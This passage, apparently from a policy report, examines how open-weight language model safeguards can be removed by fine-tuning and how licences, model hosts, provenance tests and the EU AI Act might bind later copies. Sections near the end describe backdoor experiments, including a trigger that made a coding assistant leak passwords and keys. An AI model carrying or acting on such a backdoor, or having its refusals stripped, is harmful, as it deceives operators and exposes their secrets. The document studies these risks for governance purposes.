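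A more recent approach might reduce these drawbacks. Researchers have tried to confine selected capabilities to separate parts of a model during training, so that the developer can leave those parts out of the public release. The developer could still give the complete model to vetted users, such as virologists. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small scale.

### Why values are harder to fix in place than ignorance

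According to Casper and colleagues, filtering a whole scientific or engineering field out of the training data can build a lasting safeguard into a model. Filtering out narrow scientific topics has not produced equally durable safeguards. Neither has filtering meant to change a disposition, such as how toxic a model's language is or whether it refuses harmful requests, and this limit matters for anyone writing a behaviour standard.

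A likely explanation is that restoring a model's knowledge takes more work than restoring its willingness to share it. Teaching virology to a model that has read almost nothing about it means teaching a large subject, while a model that already knows virology only has to be trained to stop declining to discuss it.

Most of what people want from an alignment standard concerns a model's dispositions, such as honesty, fairness and political neutrality. These depend on how the model uses what it knows, so a developer cannot produce them by deleting a subject from the training data. The same is true of the rule from the former prisoners in Second Life Project that a model should recommend a lawyer before a parole officer. A developer can train a model to follow such a rule, but current methods cannot reliably ensure that the model will still follow it after someone else retrains it.

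A ban on helping with biological weapons is different because the developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data as well as train the model to refuse. The few specific prohibitions that several communities might share are therefore also the part of a standard that a developer is most likely to succeed in building in before release. Even among these, filtering may help with pathogens but can do little about harassment, which requires no specialist knowledge.

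These results cover only the methods researchers have tried so far, so they don't prove that dispositions can never last. Casper and colleagues suggest that training for tamper resistance might work better if it lasted longer or began during the main training run. Until someone demonstrates this on a large model, a developer can reasonably promise that it has tested a hostile version and removed some dangerous knowledge, but not that the insurance firm's copy will be as honest as the one it released.

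## Can a licence bind later users?

Developers can't yet make a model's honesty survive retraining, but they can use the licence to forbid people from training it out. The licence lets others copy and use the model on certain conditions, such as a ban on weapons work. One condition requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same terms on the next person, so in theory the terms bind every later recipient.

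### Licences with and without limits on use

MIT and Apache 2.0, permissive licences written for ordinary software, let people sell a model or retrain it so that it refuses no requests. Anyone who shares a copy must keep the developer's notices, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to say so if they have changed the model.

Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, keep most of those freedoms but add a list of banned uses, usually about 13 according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Anyone who shares the model must pass the bans on. The RAIL for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

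Large companies often write their own licence and attach an acceptable-use policy. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". This clause comes closer to protecting an alignment standard than a list of banned uses does, because it covers removing a model's refusals. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that the clause makes no exception for good-faith safety research.

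Companies can also edit the standard lists of banned uses. CEPA found that DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model left out the usual RAIL ban on uses in justice, law enforcement and immigration, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Tencent added a ban on uses that offend the "social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions". Users could hardly know in advance what would breach that clause, and CEPA suggests it might cover a model's account of the Cultural Revolution.

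### What the most popular models use

Most popular open models have no use restrictions for later users to inherit. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 307 had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 106 referred to an acceptable-use policy, and 75 had no explicit licence.

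OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also uses Apache 2.0. Kimi K3, Inkling and GLM-5.3 came out after the January count, so the balance of licences among the leading models may have shifted. *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 alert from the law firm Cooley to business clients, describes open-weight licences as increasingly customised. Some limit commercial use or the number of users, require the developer's branding, or forbid using the model to train a competitor.

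Some developers publish a use policy alongside a permissive licence, which can leave the policy with no legal force. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, but neither their model cards nor their licences mention it. Most of the Qwen models use Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues explain that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting use and lists everything people must do when they redistribute the work. A separate policy that adds limits conflicts with the licence, and the licence will often prevail.

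### Does anyone own the weights?

For the minority of models that carry restrictions, whether the licence binds later users depends largely on whether copyright covers the model's weights. Copyright binds everyone, so a person who copies a novel without permission infringes the author's rights even if they have never read the terms. If copyright also covers weights, anyone who breaks the licence conditions loses their permission and infringes it too. If it doesn't, users don't need permission to copy the weights.

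Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, argue that weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States. American copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting a model to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the person giving the instructions the author, and Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning could apply to training. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

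The best argument that copyright covers weights is that it already covers object code, which resembles them. Software translates a programmer's source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copying object code can infringe copyright even though people can't read it, and someone who downloads a model copies every number exactly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of text that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their position seems stronger, but Chae and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the question still lacked settled precedent.

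Developers might also claim copyright in their selection of training data, but they rarely own the data, and collecting whatever is available on the internet may not be creative enough to qualify. A developer could instead train the model to memorise text the developer owns, then argue that the weights contain a copy. Making that argument would help the authors and newspapers suing AI companies, since many of them say the same about their own work. Copyright probably covers the short program that runs the weights, but users can replace that program with another.

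This analysis concerns American law, although Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have similar doubts about Canadian and European Union law. A ruling in the United States would not settle the matter elsewhere. CEPA expects any dispute over the DeepSeek and Tencent terms to go to Chinese courts.

### People who never agreed

A developer without copyright in its model could rely on contract law, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Meta and Stability AI require users to accept their terms before downloading models from the official pages, and American courts will usually treat that as agreement. Other people upload the same models to pages where visitors can download them without accepting any terms. The developer may have a claim against an uploader who promised to pass on the terms and didn't, but it has no contract with the people who download that uploader's copy.

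Even someone who clicked "accept" may have a defence. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. It can do so even when copyright doesn't protect the material itself, because otherwise companies could use contracts to fence off what Congress had left free. Courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a contract that came with a database. It reasoned that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who agree to it.
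- In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website for song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to enforce what amounted to a copyright.
- In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts from its site. He found that X was building a private copyright system over material that belonged to its users or to nobody.

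Bans on harmful use are more likely to hold up in court than bans on training a competing model. A term that forbids impersonating real people, for example, protects their privacy and has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley think that highly specific terms like this might survive, while vague ones will face more scrutiny. A ban on using a model to design a nerve agent would therefore probably do better in court than a general duty to use the model responsibly.

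### Who would sue, and for what?

The people harmed when someone breaks a licence are usually not parties to it. If someone uses Stable Diffusion to turn a woman's photograph into a sexual image, she has no agreement with the developer or the user, so she would normally have to rely on other laws. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show what it had lost. It might claim damage to its reputation or the risk of being held responsible, though Henderson and Lemley expect such losses to be hard to measure. In the X case, the judge held that the company couldn't show an injury from the copying of posts it didn't own.

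In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Developers had suspended accounts, and Meta had sent takedown notices over early copies of Llama. But none had sued the many people who made sexual images with open models, even though the licences almost always forbid it. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images, under California's law against unfair business practices.

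That may still be true. Cooley's alert describes current litigation as largely about training data and mentions no case over a use policy. But a client alert isn't a search of court records, so a smaller case could exist.

AI companies have their own reasons to avoid such a lawsuit. Many of them collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it, and a ruling that strengthens terms of use could be used against them. If they lost, other users would also learn that they could ignore restrictions they may still follow while the licence is untested.

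Laws against hacking don't make up for a licence that fails to bind later users. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system don't commit the federal hacking offence merely by breaking the rules for using it. Someone who trains the refusals out of an open model already has a full copy of it. The Copyright Office has also taken the view that getting around a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, doesn't break the separate law against bypassing digital locks.

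Licences still influence people who want to stay out of court. Cooley advises companies considering an open model to treat the licence as the first legal issue, and to check the licensing history of any version modified by someone else. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may comply to avoid expensive litigation, but they worry that the terms will also deter honest safety researchers while doing little to stop people who mean harm.

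### Why copyleft worked for software

Copyleft licences show that conditions on a work can bind its later users. The best known is the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to release its source code on the same terms. Under the GPL's third version, people who break the terms automatically lose their permission, though they get some time to correct the violation. If they keep distributing the program, they infringe its copyright.

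American courts have accepted this approach. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a developer could enforce the terms of an open-source licence as conditions on a copyright. The case concerned a different licence, the Artistic License, but the GPL depends on the same principle. Several things that make the principle work for software are missing for weights:

- **An author.** Programmers write source code, so copyright clearly covers it.
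- **Conditions about copying.** US law separates conditions tied to the copyright from other promises, which a developer can enforce only as a contract. The GPL governs what people do when they distribute copies. A ban on giving medical advice governs what they do with a copy they already have, so it might count as a mere promise even if copyright covered the weights.
- **A clear idea of a derivative.** Programmers broadly know what it means to modify or combine software. Chae and colleagues note that a model's influence can also spread through its outputs, through other models trained on them, and through systems that combine several models.
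- **Visible violations.** A company that sells a program containing GPL code leaves evidence in the product. Someone who misuses a model on their own computer may leave none.

Without copyright, the clause that requires users to pass on the same terms may be the easiest to defeat. It controls the distribution of copies, and that kind of control is reserved to copyright law. A court that follows the Genius decision could therefore enforce a developer's contractual ban on weapons work against the first user, but not the duty to pass the ban on.

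A developer can't simply add its use policy to the GPL either, because the GPL forbids extra restrictions on later versions.

### Taking the permission back

Microsoft released its WizardLM 2 model under an Apache licence in April 2024, then deleted it because nobody had completed the company's toxicity tests. By then, people had downloaded and reshared the model. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show that a developer can remove its own page but cannot withdraw an open-source licence.

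Permission under common licences ends only in narrow circumstances, if at all. The MIT licence doesn't mention revocation. Apache 2.0 ends a user's patent licence if that user sues someone claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent. The GPL ends the rights of people who break its terms. None of them lets a developer withdraw permission because a model has turned out to be dangerous.

Gagnon and colleagues propose a "Modifiable" version of each licence, such as M-Apache 2.0. The developer could later require everyone to switch to a corrected model, add new bans, or end the licence. It would have to act in good faith to prevent harm or liability, treat all users alike and give them time to adjust. In their example, a developer publishes a model that analyses how people move, to help prevent accidents at work. It then learns that people are using the model for mass surveillance, bans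 that use for everyone and gives them 30 days to comply. Anyone who had shared the model would have to pass on the change.

This would address the problem in the earlier example, where the developer fixed a flaw but the insurance firm had no duty to adopt the corrected weights. But businesses may avoid a model they could lose at a month's notice. Gagnon and colleagues reply that many companies now build their systems so they can switch models. That doesn't much help a firm that has paid to fine-tune one. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, doesn't regard software as free if its developer can revoke the licence when users have done nothing wrong.

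The proposal also requires a permission that the developer can revoke. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, a developer could end its agreement with the insurance firm, but someone who never made an agreement could keep using them. Gagnon and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that every downstream licence would change.

A statute can require licensees to stop using a model regardless of who owns the weights. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to include a licence term that preserves a model's ability to mark its output as AI-made. A developer that knows a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act then requires the licensee to stop using the model. Henderson and Lemley nevertheless expect the licence term to have little effect, and would prefer laws that directly prohibit harmful uses.

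### Making the documents work together

Chae and colleagues think licences fail partly because developers write them separately from model cards and use policies. Of their 500 models, 498 had a card, and they counted 376 with safety-related content. That count is probably too high, because they searched for keywords such as "capabilities" and "environment", which can appear in a card that never discusses safety. Meta and Google used more of the safety terms and Alibaba fewer, while a model's popularity predicted almost nothing about how much its card covered. Many cards warned that the model might produce harmful content but didn't explain what anyone had tested.

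They propose three layers that refer to one another:

| Layer | Common practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A model card, mostly about performance | A safety card covering the model's parents, how its developer aligned it, and how it behaved in realistic tests of misuse |
| Norms | No use policy, or one on a separate website | A standard use policy |
| Law | A software licence such as Apache 2.0 | A revised Apache licence that covers models, outputs and data, with the use policy attached |

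The safety card is the most useful part. It would list the other AI systems whose outputs shaped the model, which a record of parent models alone would omit. It would also state that its results apply only to one release and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must run new tests and then update or replace the card, so the insurance firm could no longer simply paste in the original model's refusal scores.

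The revised licence is less convincing. It extends the developer's grant from copyright to other intellectual property and "relevant rights", but a licence can't create rights that the developer doesn't have. Attaching the use policy would at least give notice to people who see the licence and remove the conflict with Apache's original terms. Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits would be difficult. They also propose requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, letting users report violations, giving well-documented models more prominence, and having model hosts remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. These measures don't require a court, though most need the host's cooperation. Chae and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether the three layers would reduce misuse.

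### Which copies would a licence reach?

In the running example, the developer released copy A under a licence that bans weapons work. Suppose everyone who downloads A from its official page must accept the licence, which also requires them to pass on the ban.

| Copy | Bound if copyright covers the weights | Bound if only a contract applies | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the original | Everyone who copies it | Those who accepted the terms | Businesses read the terms and mostly comply |
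| B, the insurance firm's fine-tune | The firm and anyone who copies B | The firm, but not people who download B without seeing the terms | The firm complies, and later users may not know about the ban |
| C, the anonymous re-upload | The uploader and anyone who copies C | The uploader, if they accepted the terms | Almost none, because nobody knows whom to sue |
| D, the private offline copy | The operator | The operator, if they downloaded A and accepted the terms | None, unless someone discovers the misuse |

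The developer could enforce the ban on weapons work most easily against the insurance firm, but the firm only wants to process claims. A more useful condition would require anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version to repeat the developer's refusal tests and report the results, and the firm would probably comply.

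## Can model hosts and business customers enforce a standard?

The developer has nobody to sue over an anonymous upload like copy C, but the site that stores it can quickly delete it without knowing who posted it. Cloud services that run open models can also quickly cut off a customer. Businesses that use these models have some influence too, because they can refuse models that come without proof of their origin.

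### What a download site can do

A model host can refuse an upload, or accept it only if the uploader names a licence and a parent model. It can limit downloads to approved users. It can also keep a model out of search results and rankings, put a warning in front of it, or remove it.

Hugging Face leaves much of this to the people who upload models. They can leave the fields for a model's licence and parent model blank. Simulations by Xu and colleagues suggest that compulsory labels would help auditors. Developers such as Meta choose whether visitors must accept terms before downloading a model.

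The site's content policy sets firmer limits. *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes a complete ban on sexual material involving minors and on anything illegal. The policy also restricts harassment and sexual content made without the subject's consent. Before uploading anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, users must take steps to reduce that risk. This duty covers what a model could produce as well as what its files contain, so it works like a narrow standard for model behaviour.

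Hugging Face doesn't seem to require models to keep their refusals on other subjects. It could find many of the uncensored models in 10a Labs' count by running the same word search, so it has evidently decided that removing refusals isn't enough reason to take a model down.

A milder measure for models unsuitable for some visitors is a "not-for-all-audiences" tag, which makes people click through a notice before they see the page, according to ConductAtlas. The tag may stop someone from coming across a model by accident, but it won't deter anyone who is looking for it.

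Hugging Face can also act against models that fall outside its listed categories. ConductAtlas notes that the clause allowing this sets out no criteria, process or duty to give notice. An older post, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, explains that the company considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people use it. Some discretion is hard to avoid, because the same image generator can draw a landscape or a sexual picture of somebody's neighbour. But uploaders can't easily predict how Hugging Face will use this discretion.

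Most of the site's moderation depends on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* tells users to open a menu on the model's page, choose a reason and describe the problem, which starts a public discussion where the uploader can answer. This suits a dispute over a missing licence much better than it suits a woman who has found a model built to make sexual images of her, because a public complaint may bring the model more visitors.

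Hugging Face automatically scans files for malicious code. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online-safety regulator, says in its guide *Hugging Face* that the security company Protect AI runs these scans and that users can see the results before downloading. Such a scan might catch a script that steals passwords, but it doesn't test how the model answers questions.

### What Hugging Face has removed

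In 2022, Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, a text model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse. This is the clearest case of a host restricting a language model because of its general behaviour. It was an easy case because Kilcher had set out to reproduce that abuse and had said so publicly.

Hosts have found it harder to moderate models of political figures consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported in 2023 that the site had taken down models that imitated China's president singing but left up similar models of the American president. A general rule against imitating politicians would have covered both. The article drew on Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale's study of how several platforms, including Hugging Face and Civitai, moderate models. A few weeks before the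 article appeared, Hugging Face had confirmed that China's government was blocking the site.

Even where the rule is clear, Hugging Face has enforced it inconsistently. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to generate pornographic images of female celebrities. Many had file names that stated their purpose, and all broke the site's content policy. After a journalist sent it links to them, Hugging Face removed only some, although it didn't need better detection to remove the rest.

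### What payment companies made Civitai do

Civitai, a popular site for sharing image and video models, changed its rules much faster when it risked losing its income. It sells a currency called Buzz, which users spend to generate images, so it depends on card payment processors.

Civitai's first concessions in 2025 were limited. It banned content showing incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It let models of real people stay, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money from them.

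That didn't satisfy the payment company. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost its card processor and had to pause card payments from 23 May 2025. The day before the pause, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person. The announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), said specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

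The ban covered harmless pictures as well as sexual ones, so moderators had to remove a model that drew a senator in a suit along with one that drew an actress nude. The rule was easy to apply because moderators only had to decide whether a model showed a real person. It also removed satire and ordinary portraits that no law forbade.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them, and other users organised on the chat service Discord to download the models in that time and post them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so at most about a tenth turned up there, though people may have kept or shared many others privately. The ban made these models considerably harder for a casual user to find. Hugging Face could have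 made it more effective by detecting the files when users uploaded them.

Payment companies showed that they can force a host to act, but only on matters they care about. They pressured Civitai over sexual content, which threatened their own reputations. Nothing suggests that they would cut off a site because its language models had become less honest. They also have little leverage over a site that charges nothing.

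### How could a host recognise a copy?

A host can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always produce the same hash, so a host can keep a list of hashes for models it has removed and block any upload that matches. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so someone can get around the list just by quantising the model or fine-tuning it briefly.

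**Cryptographic signatures** let people check that a file is the one its developer published. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If copy C is identical to A and still carries the signature, visitors can confirm nobody has altered it. If the uploader trained out the refusals, the signature will no longer match. But the uploader can leave the signature off, and a missing signature doesn't show that anything is wrong with the model.

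A valid signature also doesn't show whether a model is safe. The insurance firm can sign copy B with its own key even if fine-tuning made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a developer can sign a model that was dangerous from the start.

**Fingerprints** are meant to survive modification. Before release, the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase. A suspected copy that gives the same answer probably descends from that model. But further training or merging can weaken the response, and anyone who learns the phrase can train an unrelated model to give the same answer. A fingerprint is also similar to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker triggers with a chosen input, so customers who worry about backdoors may not want a fingerprint in a model they run.

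**Ancestry inference** needs no preparation by the developer. In one approach, the tester gives two models the beginnings of many texts, counts how often they choose the same next word, and checks whether they agree more than unrelated models do. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tried this on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. Their test found 80–90% of the real derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest models they tested had four billion parameters, an eighth as many as the example model.

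A host has the weights, so it can compare them directly to check whether one model was derived from another. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, while models trained separately start from different random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked when one model had gone through a lot of further training.

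Someone trying to hide a model's origin can make the comparison harder by reordering the units inside its neural network. Many units can be reordered without changing the model's answers, just as rearranging a spreadsheet's rows doesn't change the total. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which matches units by how they respond to text. It worked despite this kind of disguise, but unlike the first test, it has no mathematical guarantee about how often it will wrongly link two unrelated models.

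Even a small error rate would produce many false matches on a large site. If a test wrongly linked one in 1,000 unrelated models to copy A, a host that checked three million models would get about 3,000 false matches for that parent alone. The host would do better to have a person review each match than to let software delete the upload.

Even if a host shows that C descends from A, it still has to test C to find out whether C refuses to help with biological weapons. None of these methods works reliably on a new model trained on A's answers, because that model may behave like A without sharing any of its weights.

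### Cloud services and the firms that use them

A cloud service that runs open models has most of the controls that a developer gives up by publishing the weights, such as filtering requests and closing accounts. These controls apply only while the customer stays, and a customer who dislikes them can take the same weights to another service or run them on their own hardware.

Businesses that run the weights themselves have to supply these controls. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA that explains how. The paper sorts the dangers into 30 types, from data leaks to bias, and advises firms to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. It recommends checking the model's signature against the original publisher's and, if the model is unsigned, recording its integrity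 as an unresolved risk.

By following this advice, the insurance firm in the example could check that it had fine-tuned the developer's real weights instead of an altered upload. But a correct signature on A wouldn't show whether the firm's own fine-tuning had weakened the refusals in copy B.

Origin comes first in the paper because behavioural tests can miss deliberate sabotage. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When its trigger appeared, the model, running as a coding assistant, leaked a project's passwords and keys. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have noticed nothing. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

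Signatures would protect a firm from such changes made after the developer signed the model. They wouldn't help if the developer, or someone inside the company, had planted the backdoor. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs point out that developers of open-weight models usually don't disclose their training data, so customers can't rule this out.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend controls outside the model's weights, such as filters on requests and answers, limits on who can use the system, and human oversight. A firm can update a filter in an afternoon, while retraining a model and distributing the new weights may take too long to stop a new attack. Both companies sell products to businesses that run AI, so they aren't neutral. Their advice is sound for a firm that wants to protect itself, but the firm has to bear the cost.

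Recording an unsigned model as an open risk doesn't prevent a firm from using it. The advice would become more like an enforceable standard if large customers put it in their contracts. A hospital could refuse to buy any product built on an open model unless the model has a valid signature, a named parent and fresh refusal tests. Companies that wanted to sell to the hospital would then have to run those tests, even if the model's licence didn't require them. The insurance firm might set the same terms for its own suppliers, or offer cheaper cover to clients that did.

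So far, this is mostly a possibility. There is little public evidence that buyers or insurers have made developers change how an open model behaves, and it is too soon to know how many firms will follow the paper. Buyers are likely to ask first for what protects them. A bank, for example, has much more reason to care whether a model keeps the bank's passwords secret than whether it helps a stranger make a weapon.

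### Mirrors and weak rights of appeal

Removal mostly deters casual users. Volunteers can move thousands of models to another site within weeks, as Civitai's users did. They can also share weights directly through BitTorrent, which passes pieces of a file between users' computers, so no single company can delete it. Removal therefore matters most for the non-consensual image models, whose users often have no technical skill, and least for a well-funded group seeking help with a pathogen.

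Stricter hosts may also drive some uploaders to sites that moderate less. The public would then lose some information, because researchers can study and count altered models on Hugging Face, as 10a Labs did. This is a stronger argument for hosting uncensored text models than for hosting models that make sexual images of a named person, which harm that person wherever people use them.

Wrongly accused uploaders have little protection. Hugging Face can suspend or close an account, which cuts its owner off from every model and dataset stored there. To challenge the decision, the owner must email arguments and evidence to the company's legal address, according to ConductAtlas. Hugging Face promises to review complaints diligently, but it reviews its own decisions. GitHub gives uploaders more protection in copyright cases by publishing the removal requests it receives and letting the uploader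 file a formal reply.

A company may feel this loss for a few days, until it moves its files. The loss could be worse for a small community that keeps the only public copy of its model on Hugging Face. A model that discusses sex education in frank local slang could look like a breach to a moderator who doesn't speak the language. Before hosts take on more enforcement, they should at least give written reasons, let uploaders retrieve lawful files, and have someone other than the original moderator hear any appeal.

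Hosts also set public norms without a vote. When Civitai banned all models of real people, payment companies and the site's managers decided a question about satire and privacy that legislatures usually settle. Hosts are private businesses and may choose what to store, but their choices have more effect when most developers publish on the same site.

### What NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face changes

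NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had agreed to buy the model-sharing site for about $12.93 billion. He wrote that more than 18 million people use the site to share over three million models. He promised that it would stay open to models from every developer, and that nobody would need NVIDIA's chips to build on it.

NVIDIA expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the sale would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may lead to nothing.

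Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA the year before. NVIDIA says it is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site. It also helped build Model Risk Bench, led the drafting of SAFE with Hugging Face and three others, and co-wrote the advice to businesses. If the sale goes through, one company will have a large part in publishing models, writing the tests, advising the customers and deciding what stays online.

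Huang's promises concern competition and would be fairly easy to check, because developers of rival chips would quickly notice if their software stopped working on the site. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice if moderators treated a complaint about an NVIDIA model more leniently than one about a competitor's. If the site published each removal with its reason, outsiders could compare the two.

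It's unclear whether NVIDIA would favor stricter or looser moderation. Its chip sales give it a reason to leave models up, and it and Hugging Face both signed the July letter on open weights, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. But a company of its size has a reputation to protect and many governments to deal with, so it may find deepfake models more embarrassing than Hugging Face did. A card processor would also have much less leverage over NVIDIA than over Civitai.

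### Which copies can they reach?

| Copy | What a host can do | What business customers can do |
|---|---|---|
| A, the original | Require a licence and model card, limit access, remove the page | Check the signature, ask for test results |
| B, the insurance firm's fine-tune | All of the above, and require the firm to name A as the parent | Refuse B until the firm repeats the refusal tests |
| C, the anonymous re-upload | Look for a match with A, test it, hide it or remove it | Reject it because nobody has signed it |
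| D, the private offline copy | Nothing | Nothing |

Hosts make the most difference with copy C, but they could also help with B without judging anyone's values. When the developer publishes corrected weights for A, Hugging Face could notify the owner of every page that lists A as its parent and show visitors that a newer version exists. The insurance firm would still have to decide whether to repeat its fine-tuning, but its customers could see if it hadn't.

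## What can governments enforce, and against whom?

Hugging Face can choose whether to tell the insurance firm about corrected weights. A government could require that notice and fine Hugging Face for failing to send it, because it is a company with offices and a bank account. Most AI laws apply to the developer for the same reason. A few newer laws cover anyone who makes or keeps a certain kind of model, so they can apply even to someone who works offline.

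### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer, including a foreign one, that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If the 32-billion-parameter model in the running example took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, that would be about 40 times the threshold.

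Developers of such models must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to firms that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model as open source are exempt from the first two duties and don't have to appoint a representative. The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already made the model fairly transparent. But weights don't reveal what the developer trained the model on, so the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory.

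To qualify, the developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires companies with many users to sign a separate agreement. Collecting personal data in exchange for access counts as charging, unless the developer uses the data only for security.

The exemption doesn't require training code or detailed information about the data, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. Unlike the Initiative, the Commission also allows a licence to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular groups. A developer could therefore ban weapons work and keep the exemption. A developer that bans a long list of uses is less certain to keep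 it, because another paragraph of the guidelines describes the permitted restrictions much more narrowly.

### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

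| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign developers | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | No | Yes |
| Test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks | No | Yes |
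| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | Yes |

Developers who release a model openly do not have to describe it, because people can inspect it for themselves. Open release does not make a dangerous model safer, so this reason for the exemption does not apply when the main concern is danger.

Some of the duties fit open weights badly, though. Protecting a model from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes the weights. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the Act also obliges developers to monitor a model once it is on the market. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its ability to do that.

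The example model is at two-fifths of the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer must publish a summary of the training data, but the rules for general-purpose models don't require it to check whether the model helps with biological weapons. The threshold may also miss small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, because the guidelines don't count the computation used to train the larger model. The Commission could fill this gap by designating such a model as a systemic risk, if it notices the model in time.

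### Does fine-tuning make someone a provider?

The Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. The Commission regards someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

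This test dates from July 2025, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* still included it in April 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Act's July 2026 amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The numbers may still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities.

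A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:
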